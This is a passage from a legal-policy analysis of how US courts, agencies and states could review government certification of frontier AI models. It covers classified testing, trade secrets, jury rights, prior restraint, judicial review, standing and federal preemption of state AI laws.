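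Security clearances could settle much of this. According to Anthropic's California case, the company already holds a top secret clearance for its facilities, so some of its staff could presumably look at a classified test. But the vetting took 18 months, and a developer without a clearance has 30 days. Congress could require developers above a certain size to arrange clearances in advance, or create a panel of cleared outside lawyers to argue for companies that have none. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on such lawyers since 2015. Officials could also give every developer its own model's answers, with the classified questions removed if necessary.

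Judges are uneasy about secret evidence too. When the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale in January 2025, Justice Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased the Court had not considered classified material that the government had kept from TikTok's lawyers.

### Trade secrets

The developer also has information to protect. Testers may see the model's weights, its safeguards and details of its training that competitors would pay a great deal for. In the main case on government disclosure of such information, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency its research so that it could sell its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them or uses them for a competitor's benefit.

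Whether the government has to pay a company for disclosing its data depends on what the law promised when the company submitted the data. The pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when the statute warned companies that the agency could use and disclose some of their data.

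Without a written promise of confidentiality, a developer that gives the NSA a model under the voluntary framework is in a position closest to Monsanto's before 1972, because the executive order creates no enforceable rights. Federal employees who leak trade secrets commit a crime, but the Court did not treat that as a guarantee of confidentiality to Monsanto. The July FRONTIER text protects developers better. It exempts IVO reports from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, lets developers remove trade secrets from the public versions, and requires rules to protect those secrets. But the bill gives a developer no hearing if the Under Secretary finds that it has removed too much, even though disclosure cannot be undone.

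Congress could also copy the post-1978 pesticide law and warn developers that the government may share their data. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) would support that, since a company that doesn't like the terms can decline to sell. But the Court limited this reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), holding that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a valuable government benefit that may come with conditions, while selling raisins is not. Developers would argue that selling software isn't a government benefit either. A model that can help with a pathogen looks a lot more like a pesticide, though, so a law covering only frontier models would have a better chance of being upheld than one covering all AI.

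Compensation would not help a developer much if somebody stole its secrets. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and if a foreign government stole them, the theft would probably not count as a taking by the US government. This risk is a good reason to test models on the developer's own machines where possible.

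### Fines and juries

A developer that violated a FRONTIER emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day, or $450 million if it defied a provisional order for the full 45 days. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine a hedge fund manager for fraud in its in-house proceedings. The manager had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment because fines are meant to punish and fraud is the kind of claim that courts of law have always heard.

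In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined the large mobile carriers nearly $200 million for mishandling customers' location data. The commission sets such fines itself, but a carrier that refuses to pay can get a jury trial if the Justice Department sues to collect. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's fine, while two other appeals courts upheld fines on Verizon and T-Mobile. The courts disagreed over whether a trial that a company can get only by refusing to pay and waiting to be sued satisfies its right to a jury, and the Supreme Court took up the question in 2026.

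The July text doesn't depend on the answer, because the Attorney General would have to sue in federal court for any penalty, including smaller ones such as those for refusing an IVO access. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would decide whether the developer was liable and the judge would set the amount. A certifier that could impose fines itself would be open to challenge under *Jarkesy*. Its best defence would be *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed an agency to fine employers under workplace safety rules that had no equivalent in the common law.

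The jury in a FRONTIER case would have little to decide, however. The bill forbids the court to reconsider a final order's validity in a penalty suit, so jurors could decide whether the developer had kept the model running but not whether the model was dangerous. The Supreme Court allowed a similar restriction for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944) because sellers had another way to challenge the rules. Developers would also have another way to challenge a final order. But if a provisional order lapses and no final order follows, the bill provides no court review of it, except on constitutional claims about the law itself. Wilfully violating the provisional order would still be a crime. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), a case about deportation orders, the Court held that an administrative order can't be the basis of a criminal conviction unless the defendant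 had some meaningful review of it, so the government would have trouble convicting anyone for ignoring a lapsed order. The sponsors should let courts review lapsed orders when somebody faces a penalty for breaking one.

### Is a refusal a prior restraint?

A developer could also argue that a rule against releasing a model without a licence is a prior restraint, meaning an order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. The argument depends on treating publishing a model, or letting it answer questions, as speech.

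*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets the conditions for licensing speech. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors, although the state agreed that they would have passed it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It held that the censor must start the court case and prove that the film is unprotected, that any ban before the court rules must be short, and that the court must rule promptly. The FRONTIER emergency power would fail this test because the developer has to sue, the ban can last for weeks before a court reviews it, and the court is told to act quickly but has no deadline for a decision.

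The nearest precedent for AI involved encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit held in 1999 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government loosened its rules before the court issued a new one.

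The first reply to the developer is that a model's weights are unlike source code, which programmers read to learn from each other. Nobody reads a trillion weights. A model's answers look like speech, but it is unclear whose. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Users might still have a right to receive a model's answers even if the model has no speech rights.

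Another reply is that the government may regulate what a program does even if the program is also speech. The Second Circuit took this view in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld an order against publishing software that unlocked DVDs. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used the same test, and ruled for the government.

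This reply works well for a model that breaks into computers by itself, but less well for one that explains how to make a pathogen, because there the certifier is worried about the content of the explanation. The government would then argue instead that the information is dangerous. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the government dropped the case once similar information appeared elsewhere. The July text fits that reasoning fairly well, because information that people can easily find elsewhere doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk. An order could also be limited to a single use, so the Secretary could require a filter on dangerous biology without restricting the model's other answers.

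Courts would probably treat suspending a model on a company's own servers as regulating a service. An order against publishing weights is much closer to Bernstein's case, and more likely to fail. Unfortunately, wrongly allowing weights to be published is a mistake that can't be undone.

Congress could apply *Freedman*'s rules by statute to open weights alone. The Secretary could block publication for, say, 14 days, and would then have to go to court and prove the danger. The judge would have to rule by a deadline. If the government was wrong, the developer would lose a few weeks, and the government already has to assemble the same evidence for the hearing.

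The First Amendment also protects a developer from being suspended as punishment for its opinions, but the two Anthropic cases show how hard that is to prove. The California court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for criticizing it. The majority in Washington agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that it had not caused the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the judges relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon made the designation only after the company refused a contract term in February 2026. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that had criticized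 the government for years before its model was suspended, unless the suspension closely followed a new statement.

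## Judicial review of safety decisions

A developer denied certification can ask a federal court to overturn the decision. The court normally reviews only the file the agency had when it decided, and it will not retest the model. How much the court defers to the agency depends on the kind of mistake the developer alleges.

Suppose a licensing law requires the certifier to approve any frontier model that does not give "material assistance" in making a biological weapon. The certifier asks a model 200 questions about laboratory problems that usually defeat beginners. The model answers 70 percent correctly, above the certifier's limit of 50 percent. The developer responds with its own trial, in which beginners who used the model got no further in a laboratory than beginners who did not. The certifier refuses the licence because of the model's score on the questions.

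### What the statute means

The developer could argue that "material assistance" means help that makes a practical difference to somebody, and that a quiz can't show this. The meaning of the phrase is a question of law. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find the agency's reading persuasive. If the judge agrees with the developer about "material assistance", the refusal fails, even if the certifier designed its quiz carefully.

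Congress can still leave the choice to the agency, for example by writing "material assistance, as determined by the Secretary". The court would then decide only the limits of that discretion and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within them. The July FRONTIER text has no such phrase in its definition of acceptable risk. A court might treat "anticipated benefits" as loose enough to imply some discretion, or it might decide for itself whether a developer's profits count. The Attorney General could impose one reading on every federal official, but the court would not have to follow it.

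*Loper Bright* also makes mistaken readings of a statute harder to correct. Under *Chevron*, an agency could usually change its reading of an unclear statute as the science improved. If a court now rules that only laboratory trials can prove "material assistance", the certifier would need a new statute or a reversal by a higher court before it could rely on a better quiz.

### Reasons and evidence

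The developer could also complain that the certifier ignored its trial. A court would consider this under arbitrary-and-capricious review. Under the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. The agency in that case had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because it expected people to detach the belts. The Supreme Court overturned the decision because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

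The Court applied this test strictly in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had written a plan for 23 states to cut ozone pollution that drifts across state lines, but court orders in related cases then removed 12 of them. The Supreme Court suspended the plan, five to four, because the EPA had not properly explained whether it still made sense for the remaining states. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that hardly anyone had raised this point with the EPA and that the agency's method did not depend on the number of states. An agency can lose over one unanswered objection, so developers have reason to put every serious objection in writing before the certifier decides.

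A court will very probably overturn the refusal if the certifier did not mention the developer's trial, but will probably uphold it if the certifier explained that the trial had only a dozen beginners in each group and could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The certifier can't offer that explanation for the first time in court, because courts judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. Even if the developer wins, it may gain little, because the court would normally send the case back and the certifier could refuse again with better reasons.

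### Scientific predictions

The hardest argument for the developer to win is that the quiz poorly predicts real danger. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court did so because the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty of that assumption and was making predictions at the frontiers of science, where a court must be "at its most deferential".

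*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) shows that this deference survived *Loper Bright*. An appeals court had rejected the environmental study for an 88-mile railway in Utah because the study did not fully examine the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far such a study should go.

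If the certifier writes that quiz scores are an imperfect guide but the best available before release, a judge will almost certainly accept that. The developer's lawyers would therefore try to present their complaint as something other than a scientific disagreement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing only the scorer can raise the share of answers rated unsafe from 12 to 97 percent. If the certifier never checked whether a second scorer agreed with the first, the developer could argue that the certifier failed to consider an important problem, and courts review that kind of claim more closely than a disputed prediction.

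### Tests that a court will not review

Unless another statute provides for review, a developer can use the APA to challenge an official statement about its model only if the statement is "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the decision determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences.

A voluntary CAISI test fails the second condition, since the developer can release the model whatever the result. Commercial damage to the developer does not change that. In 1993 the EPA published a report classifying secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer, and tobacco companies sued, arguing that the report was pushing cities and employers to ban smoking. A trial judge annulled much of it. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), the Fourth Circuit ruled that the judge had no power to hear the case, because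 the report itself did not bind anyone.

A designation under the NSA's classified benchmark is also unreviewable until it has a legal effect. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps had found that a peat company's land contained protected wetlands. The finding did not order the company to do anything, but it denied the company the protection from government lawsuits that a finding of no wetlands would have given. The Supreme Court held that this legal effect made the finding reviewable. If a purchasing rule barred agencies from buying models above the NSA's threshold, the designation would probably become reviewable for the same reason.

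### The FRONTIER Act's review clause

Section 8(k) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives replaces much of the ordinary law for emergency orders. It provides that a provisional order is not final agency action, and it bars courts from suspending or reviewing one until the Secretary issues a final order. In the hypothetical version of Anthropic's June case, the provisional order took effect on June 12 and the final order came on July 22, so the developer would have waited 40 days before a judge could consider whether the Secretary had the facts right.

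Drug law gives companies more access to the courts. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can immediately suspend a pharmacy's registration to dispense controlled drugs if it finds an imminent danger to the public, but the statute lets a court dissolve the suspension at any time. In *Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (D.D.C. 2026), the DEA had suspended the registration of a Florida pharmacy with hundreds of customers in December 2025. The pharmacy asked the DEA to explain the basis for the order and never heard back. Many of its customers went elsewhere, but it could challenge the suspension in court. A developer under a provisional FRONTIER order could sue only on certain constitutional claims.

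Congress has some power to postpone court review like this, but *Delayed Judicial Review* (2019) discusses a constitutional limit that applies when people have to risk ruinous penalties to get a hearing in court. The relevant factors are how severe the punishment is, whether someone whose challenge fails still has a reasonable chance of avoiding punishment, and whether it is possible to obey the order and still challenge it. A FRONTIER order does badly on the first factor because of the bill's daily fines and prison terms. It does better on the second because the fine is a maximum and a judge could set it low. On the third, a developer that obeys can sue once there is a final order, but can never challenge the reasons for a provisional order that lapses. Congress could fix this by letting the court hear a challenge to any provisional order that has lasted more than, say, 14 days.

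The clause does preserve claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, violates the Constitution. This follows *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), in which the maker of Tasers argued that the Federal Trade Commission's structure was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court unanimously let the company sue before the commission had finished its case, because a hearing before an unlawfully structured agency is an injury that a later appeal can't undo.

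But a developer's best constitutional claim might be that the Secretary suspended its model to punish it for criticizing the President. Because that claim concerns one order, the exception does not clearly cover it. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said it would read a statute as barring constitutional claims from court only if Congress was very clear. A judge might use that rule to hear the retaliation claim early, though the government would reply that Congress was clear, and that in most cases the bill only delays the claim.

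The July text also makes it hard to get a stay, which suspends an agency's order while a court considers the case. Normally a court can grant a stay if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and if a stay is in the public interest. Under section 8(k)(4), the court may stay a final order "only if" it "determines" that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this would require the developer to win its case before it could get temporary relief. The government, by contrast, could get an injunction enforcing the order without showing irreparable harm. Replacing "determines" with "finds it likely", for stays only, would restore the usual test.

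All challenges to emergency orders would go to the federal district court in Washington, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. This lets one court build some expertise and keeps developers from shopping for a friendly judge. But the exception for constitutional claims refers to "a court of the United States", so a developer might sue in California over the Secretary's authority while contesting the facts in Washington. Such unclear clauses can lead to duplicate litigation. After two rulings that it was in the wrong court, the shipping company Matson filed parallel challenges to a maritime order in the district court and the D.C. Circuit and asked both for urgent relief, according to an opinion on Justia.

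Section 8(k) does not cover the Act's regulations, such as the rules for IVOs. Developers could challenge those under the APA in many parts of the country, including Texas, where the Fifth Circuit has been receptive to arguments about delegation. They could also sue years later, because the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the six-year limit for APA suits starts when a rule injures the particular plaintiff. A company founded in 2033 could therefore challenge a rule written in 2027. A 60-day limit, which Congress has imposed in many other safety laws, would provide more certainty.

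Section 8(l)(3), just after the review clause, is the most useful provision for developers. If an official restricts a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route, the provision makes the restriction unenforceable and lets the developer sue in Washington at once. Today, a company that gets an export-control letter like Anthropic's has few ways to challenge it in court because the APA's review provisions don't apply. Oddly, a developer would get before a judge faster when challenging an unauthorized letter than when challenging a proper provisional order.

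### Review under the other bills

Litigation would follow a different pattern under the MONITOR Act's licensing regime. The APA would apply unless Congress wrote a special review clause. A license refusal is plainly final agency action, so the developer could sue immediately, probably in its home district.

Interim relief would help a developer much less against a refusal to license a model than against an order taking one off the market. If a court suspends the order, the model can go back on sale, but suspending a refusal still leaves the developer without a licence. The developer would need an order telling the certifier to approve the model, or at least to allow its temporary release, and judges are far more reluctant to grant those. The same applies if the certifier never decides and Congress has set no deadline.

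Under the revised FRONTIER bill, judicial review depends on which power the government uses to block a model. If it uses the emergency power and section 8(k) is unchanged since July, the analysis above still applies. If it uses a separate power that has no review clause of its own, the developer would have the ordinary APA remedies, including a stay based on likely success on the merits, leaving it better off than under an emergency order.

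### When the certifier wrongly says yes

If the certifier approves a model whose safeguards don't work, the developer has no reason to challenge the approval. Anyone else who wants to sue needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone and did not prescribe it lacked standing to challenge the FDA's decisions to make it easier to get.

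People at risk from a product can sometimes sue before it hurts them. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimate implied that two to four of the group's roughly half a million members would get skin cancer because of the exemptions.

The same reasoning works badly for catastrophes. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people, the chance that it would kill a particular American is about one in 3.4 million, even if every victim were American. A group with half a million members could expect about 0.15 deaths among them. The environmental group could be fairly confident that at least one member would get skin cancer, because those cases happen independently. The epidemic is a single event, so there is at least a 9,999 in 10,000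 chance that the model harms no member. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit said that plaintiffs who sue over an increased risk must show both a substantial increase in the risk and a substantial probability of harm. A small chance of a disaster that could kill a million people may therefore give nobody standing.

A rival company could more easily show an injury, since it loses sales to the approved model. According to Notice & Comment, a court recently heard a challenge from an airline that had lost a subsidized route to another carrier. The airline sued under a statute that lets anyone with a "substantial interest" in the order seek review, but it lost on the merits. Rivals know the technology well, but they would sue when it suited their business.

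States may be the most promising plaintiffs. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court gave Massachusetts, which was losing coastline to rising seas, "special solicitude" and let it challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. The Court has since been less willing to let states sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states could not challenge federal immigration enforcement priorities, although the policy cost them money.

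A statute can also prevent states from challenging a safety decision in court. *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) is similar to a dispute over open model weights because it concerned computer files that nobody can recall once they are online. The State Department had removed files for 3D-printed guns from its list of controlled weapons, and 22 states and the District of Columbia won an order blocking the change. The Ninth Circuit vacated the order because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what goes on the list. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected Texas's challenge to a licence for storing nuclear waste in the state. The statute allowed only a "party" to the licensing proceeding to sue, and Texas had only submitted comments.

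### When the certifier does nothing

Under the July FRONTIER text there might be no approval to challenge, because an IVO's favourable report is a private firm's opinion and so isn't agency action. If an IVO reported an imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary ignored it, the main obstacle to a lawsuit would be *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). In that case, death-row prisoners had asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use it had never approved. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively can't review a decision not to enforce the law, because an agency has to choose how to use its limited resources. The presumption doesn't apply if the statute tells the agency when it must act. The FRONTIER bill provides that the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so the presumption would probably hold.

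| Decision | Developer | People at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test result | Can't sue under the APA | Can't sue under the APA |
| Provisional FRONTIER order | Must wait for a final order, apart from some constitutional claims | No reason to sue |
| Final FRONTIER order | Can sue in Washington | No reason to sue |
| Secretary ignores a warning | No reason to sue | Almost certainly can't sue |
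| Licence refused | Can sue | No reason to sue |
| Licence wrongly granted | No reason to sue | Can sue only with standing |

Under these rules, courts would review a certifier's refusals but rarely its approvals, which would give it a reason to approve in doubtful cases. Critics of the FDA describe the opposite pressure. Officials there are blamed when they approve a harmful drug, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good one. That pressure is probably weaker for frontier models, because an official who approves a model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster will almost certainly never be blamed for one.

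### Letting the public sue

Congress could write a broader review clause. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2618. Judicial review*, which covers toxic chemicals, "any person" may challenge certain EPA rules and orders in a court of appeals within 60 days. Another clause in the U.S. Code lets a court review a "rule, order, or denial" and requires substantial evidence for all three, so the agency has to justify refusing to act as well as acting. A plaintiff would still need standing, a constitutional requirement that Congress can't waive.

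Giving the Secretary a duty that courts can enforce would help more. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), courts can compel an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but can't order it to do a better job in general. A duty to answer every IVO referral in writing by a deadline would qualify, and Congress could expressly let state attorneys general sue to enforce it. A state denied an answer it was legally owed would have a more concrete injury than a state worried about an epidemic. The written answer would also give a court something to review if a later plaintiff had standing.

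The main objection to letting the public challenge approvals in court is delay. Rivals and political opponents could use lawsuits to hold up a safe model, and a developer with a two-week launch window might settle a weak claim. Most challenges would also fail unless the certifier had ignored important evidence, because courts would defer to an approval based on a disputed quiz just as they would to a refusal based on one. A short deadline for suing, no automatic stay, and a rule that challengers must first have raised their point with the certifier would limit the delay. Those limits are probably enough for a model that stays on the company's servers. A lawsuit over open weights is useless unless it pauses the release, so Congress would have to allow a brief automatic stay there.

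Ordinary damages claims are another legal option. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A victim could then sue the company without showing that the government had made a mistake, but only after the harm had occurred.

### Winning too late

Even a developer with a strong case may find its model obsolete before the court rules, because several generations of models can appear in the months a case takes. The challenge to the law forcing TikTok's sale started in the D.C. Circuit instead of a district court, and every court involved hurried, but it still took just over eight months from the first filing to the Supreme Court's decision. Anthropic's suits over its supply chain designations did not produce rulings on the merits until August and September.

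*Choice of Forum* (2024), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), compares starting judicial review in a district court with going directly to a court of appeals. District courts are better at hearing witnesses, which could matter when experts disagree about a test. Starting there also allows a second review on appeal, but the extra level takes time. For an order that lasts 90 days, Congress could keep the district court and give it 30 days to decide.

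Courts can grant interim relief quickly when the law allows it. In November 2025 the D.C. Circuit temporarily blocked an emergency federal rule on truckers' licences and three days later suspended it for the rest of the case, according to FreightWaves' *Inside the Legal Battle That Could Reshape Commercial Licensing*. In 2020 a district court let states challenge changes at the Postal Service without first going through its regulator, partly because the regulator could take 90 days (opinion on FindLaw). A FRONTIER developer could make the same argument about delay, but courts would have much less freedom because Congress would have addressed the delay in the statute. The National Law Review makes a similar point about a recent Supreme Court immigration case in which Congress had limited the usual APA review.

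A case can also become moot, meaning that no live dispute remains for the court to decide. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within weeks, and a Secretary who expected to lose could do the same. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a man sued over his placement on the no-fly list, and the government then removed him and said it would not put him back based on the information it had at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the government had not shown that it would not repeat the conduct. Courts also hear disputes that end too quickly to be fully litigated and are likely to recur between the same parties, and a series of 90-day orders fits that description fairly well.

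Replacing a suspended model might not end the case. By default, a FRONTIER order also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights. Developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones, so the replacement could be unlawful from its first day, and the developer would still have reason to challenge the order. But it could not recover lost sales under the APA, which doesn't allow money damages against the government.

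The reach of a court's order depends on what the developer challenged. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that federal courts probably lack power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the lawsuit. A developer that defeated an executive order on AI testing would therefore normally win relief only for itself. With about five frontier developers, the others could file their own suits.

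For agency rules, by contrast, *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA* (2026) points out that the APA separately lets courts postpone or set aside an agency action, and that this relief almost by definition benefits more than the plaintiffs. The Court expressly left that power unresolved in *CASA*. A developer that wanted to get rid of an IVO rule for the whole industry should therefore challenge the Under Secretary's regulation rather than any presidential order behind it.

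*CASA* would also be a smaller obstacle than it looks for a member of the public who could show standing. The Court's example was a neighbour who plays loud music all night. A judge can order the music off, even though this also helps the rest of the street, because nothing less would give the plaintiff complete relief. Similarly, a court can't protect one person from an epidemic that a model could help cause while the model stays available to everyone else.

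## State and European certifiers

Most obstacles to an independent certifier come from how the US Constitution structures the federal government. States and foreign governments can structure their agencies differently.

### What a state constitution allows

In *Highland Farms Dairy v. Agnew* (1937), a dairy argued that Virginia had improperly given lawmaking power to its milk commission. The Supreme Court held that how a state divides power among its bodies is normally a question for the state. Neither the federal nondelegation doctrine nor *Slaughter* therefore limits state agencies. If its constitution permits, a state could create an AI safety board that licenses frontier models and whose members the governor can't fire without cause.

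California's constitution probably allows a certifier that is independent of the governor. The governor can't dismiss members of the state's Public Utilities Commission, because the constitution leaves that to the legislature, which needs cause and a two-thirds vote of each house. The legislature can also limit the governor's control by ordinary statute. In *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005), the California Supreme Court upheld a commission that can refuse building permits along the coast, even though legislative leaders appointed two-thirds of its members. *Buckley v. Valeo* would rule out a federal commission appointed that way.

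The Illinois constitution lets the governor remove appointees for incompetence, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Lunding v. Walker* (1976), the state's supreme court held that judges could review the governor's reasons for dismissing a member of the election board. The court drew on *Humphrey's Executor*, but it can keep its own rule even though that federal precedent no longer stands.

Some states are stricter than the federal courts about giving power to private bodies. Texas let cotton growers vote to put a private foundation in charge of eradicating boll weevils, and the foundation charged growers whether or not they had voted for it. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court held that the legislature had given the foundation too much power with too little supervision. A Texas law that relied on private AI auditors would have to pass the same test.

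Due process also binds the states. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring most neighbours' consent to build a home for the elderly poor, because no official could overrule neighbours who refused out of selfishness or caprice. So a state couldn't let a private auditor veto a model with no appeal. The state would also owe a developer a hearing before or soon after suspending its licence, as the Court required for a driver in Georgia and a racehorse trainer in New York.

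### What three states have enacted

No state has created a licensing board for AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Legislatures in California and New York passed stronger bills, but neither became law as passed. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required yearly audits and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's bill, passed in June 2025, included a similar ban on risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban. CSIS found that, across the country, the strictest bills failed and moderate ones passed.

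| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
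| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can an official block a release? | No | No | No |

Illinois is the only state that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit covers compliance with the statute, and the developer must publish a redacted report (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Only the Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

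Suppose a developer releases the model that gives competent help with a pathogen, and does so in Chicago in 2028. If the company's own framework forbids the release, the auditor should report a violation, and the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI could easily accept that expense to launch on time. If the framework permits the release, the audit may find nothing wrong.

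State legislators have also come under federal pressure. A frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the Utah Senate in 2026 after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force. Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator and will join the state Senate.

### Federal preemption

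Congress can override state law on any subject within its powers, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, so the task force needs an existing statute or a constitutional rule to rely on. The White House has since asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*).

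The preemption clause in Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas it covers. One of those areas is auditing, which includes any assessment or certification of catastrophic risk by someone other than the developer, and any duty to get approval before release. The clause would end the Illinois audits before the first one is due and rule out a state licensing board.

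The meaning of "new" is less clear. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But a state could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes nothing new. The developer would reply that the clause bars enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which makes little sense if every existing law survives. The developer has the better argument, but Congress could settle the point by naming the statutes.

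The clause may also leave states more room than its sponsors intended. It refers to "an AI model" of any size, but the bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it comes from a frontier model. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall below the federal threshold, so on a literal reading a state could still require its developer to hire an auditor or apply for a licence.

States would keep control over their own purchases in any case. California could refuse to buy any model without a certificate from the state's own safety board, and developers that wanted the state's business would apply for one. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue to enforce the federal duties. They would normally have to notify the US Attorney General first, and a federal suit over the same violations would take priority over theirs.

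The sponsors argue for a single national rule. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill for replacing fifty sets of state rules with uniform ones (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The argument for uniformity has some merit for AI law in general, but it is weaker for frontier models. DLA Piper (2026) found the three state laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

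Trahan's November revision and the SAFE AI outline would both let states keep stricter rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a bill Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September would instead override state AI laws, create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Stan also reports that the senators were still arguing over who would run the tests. They had published no text by then, although Semafor called theirs the only bill with a chance before 2027.

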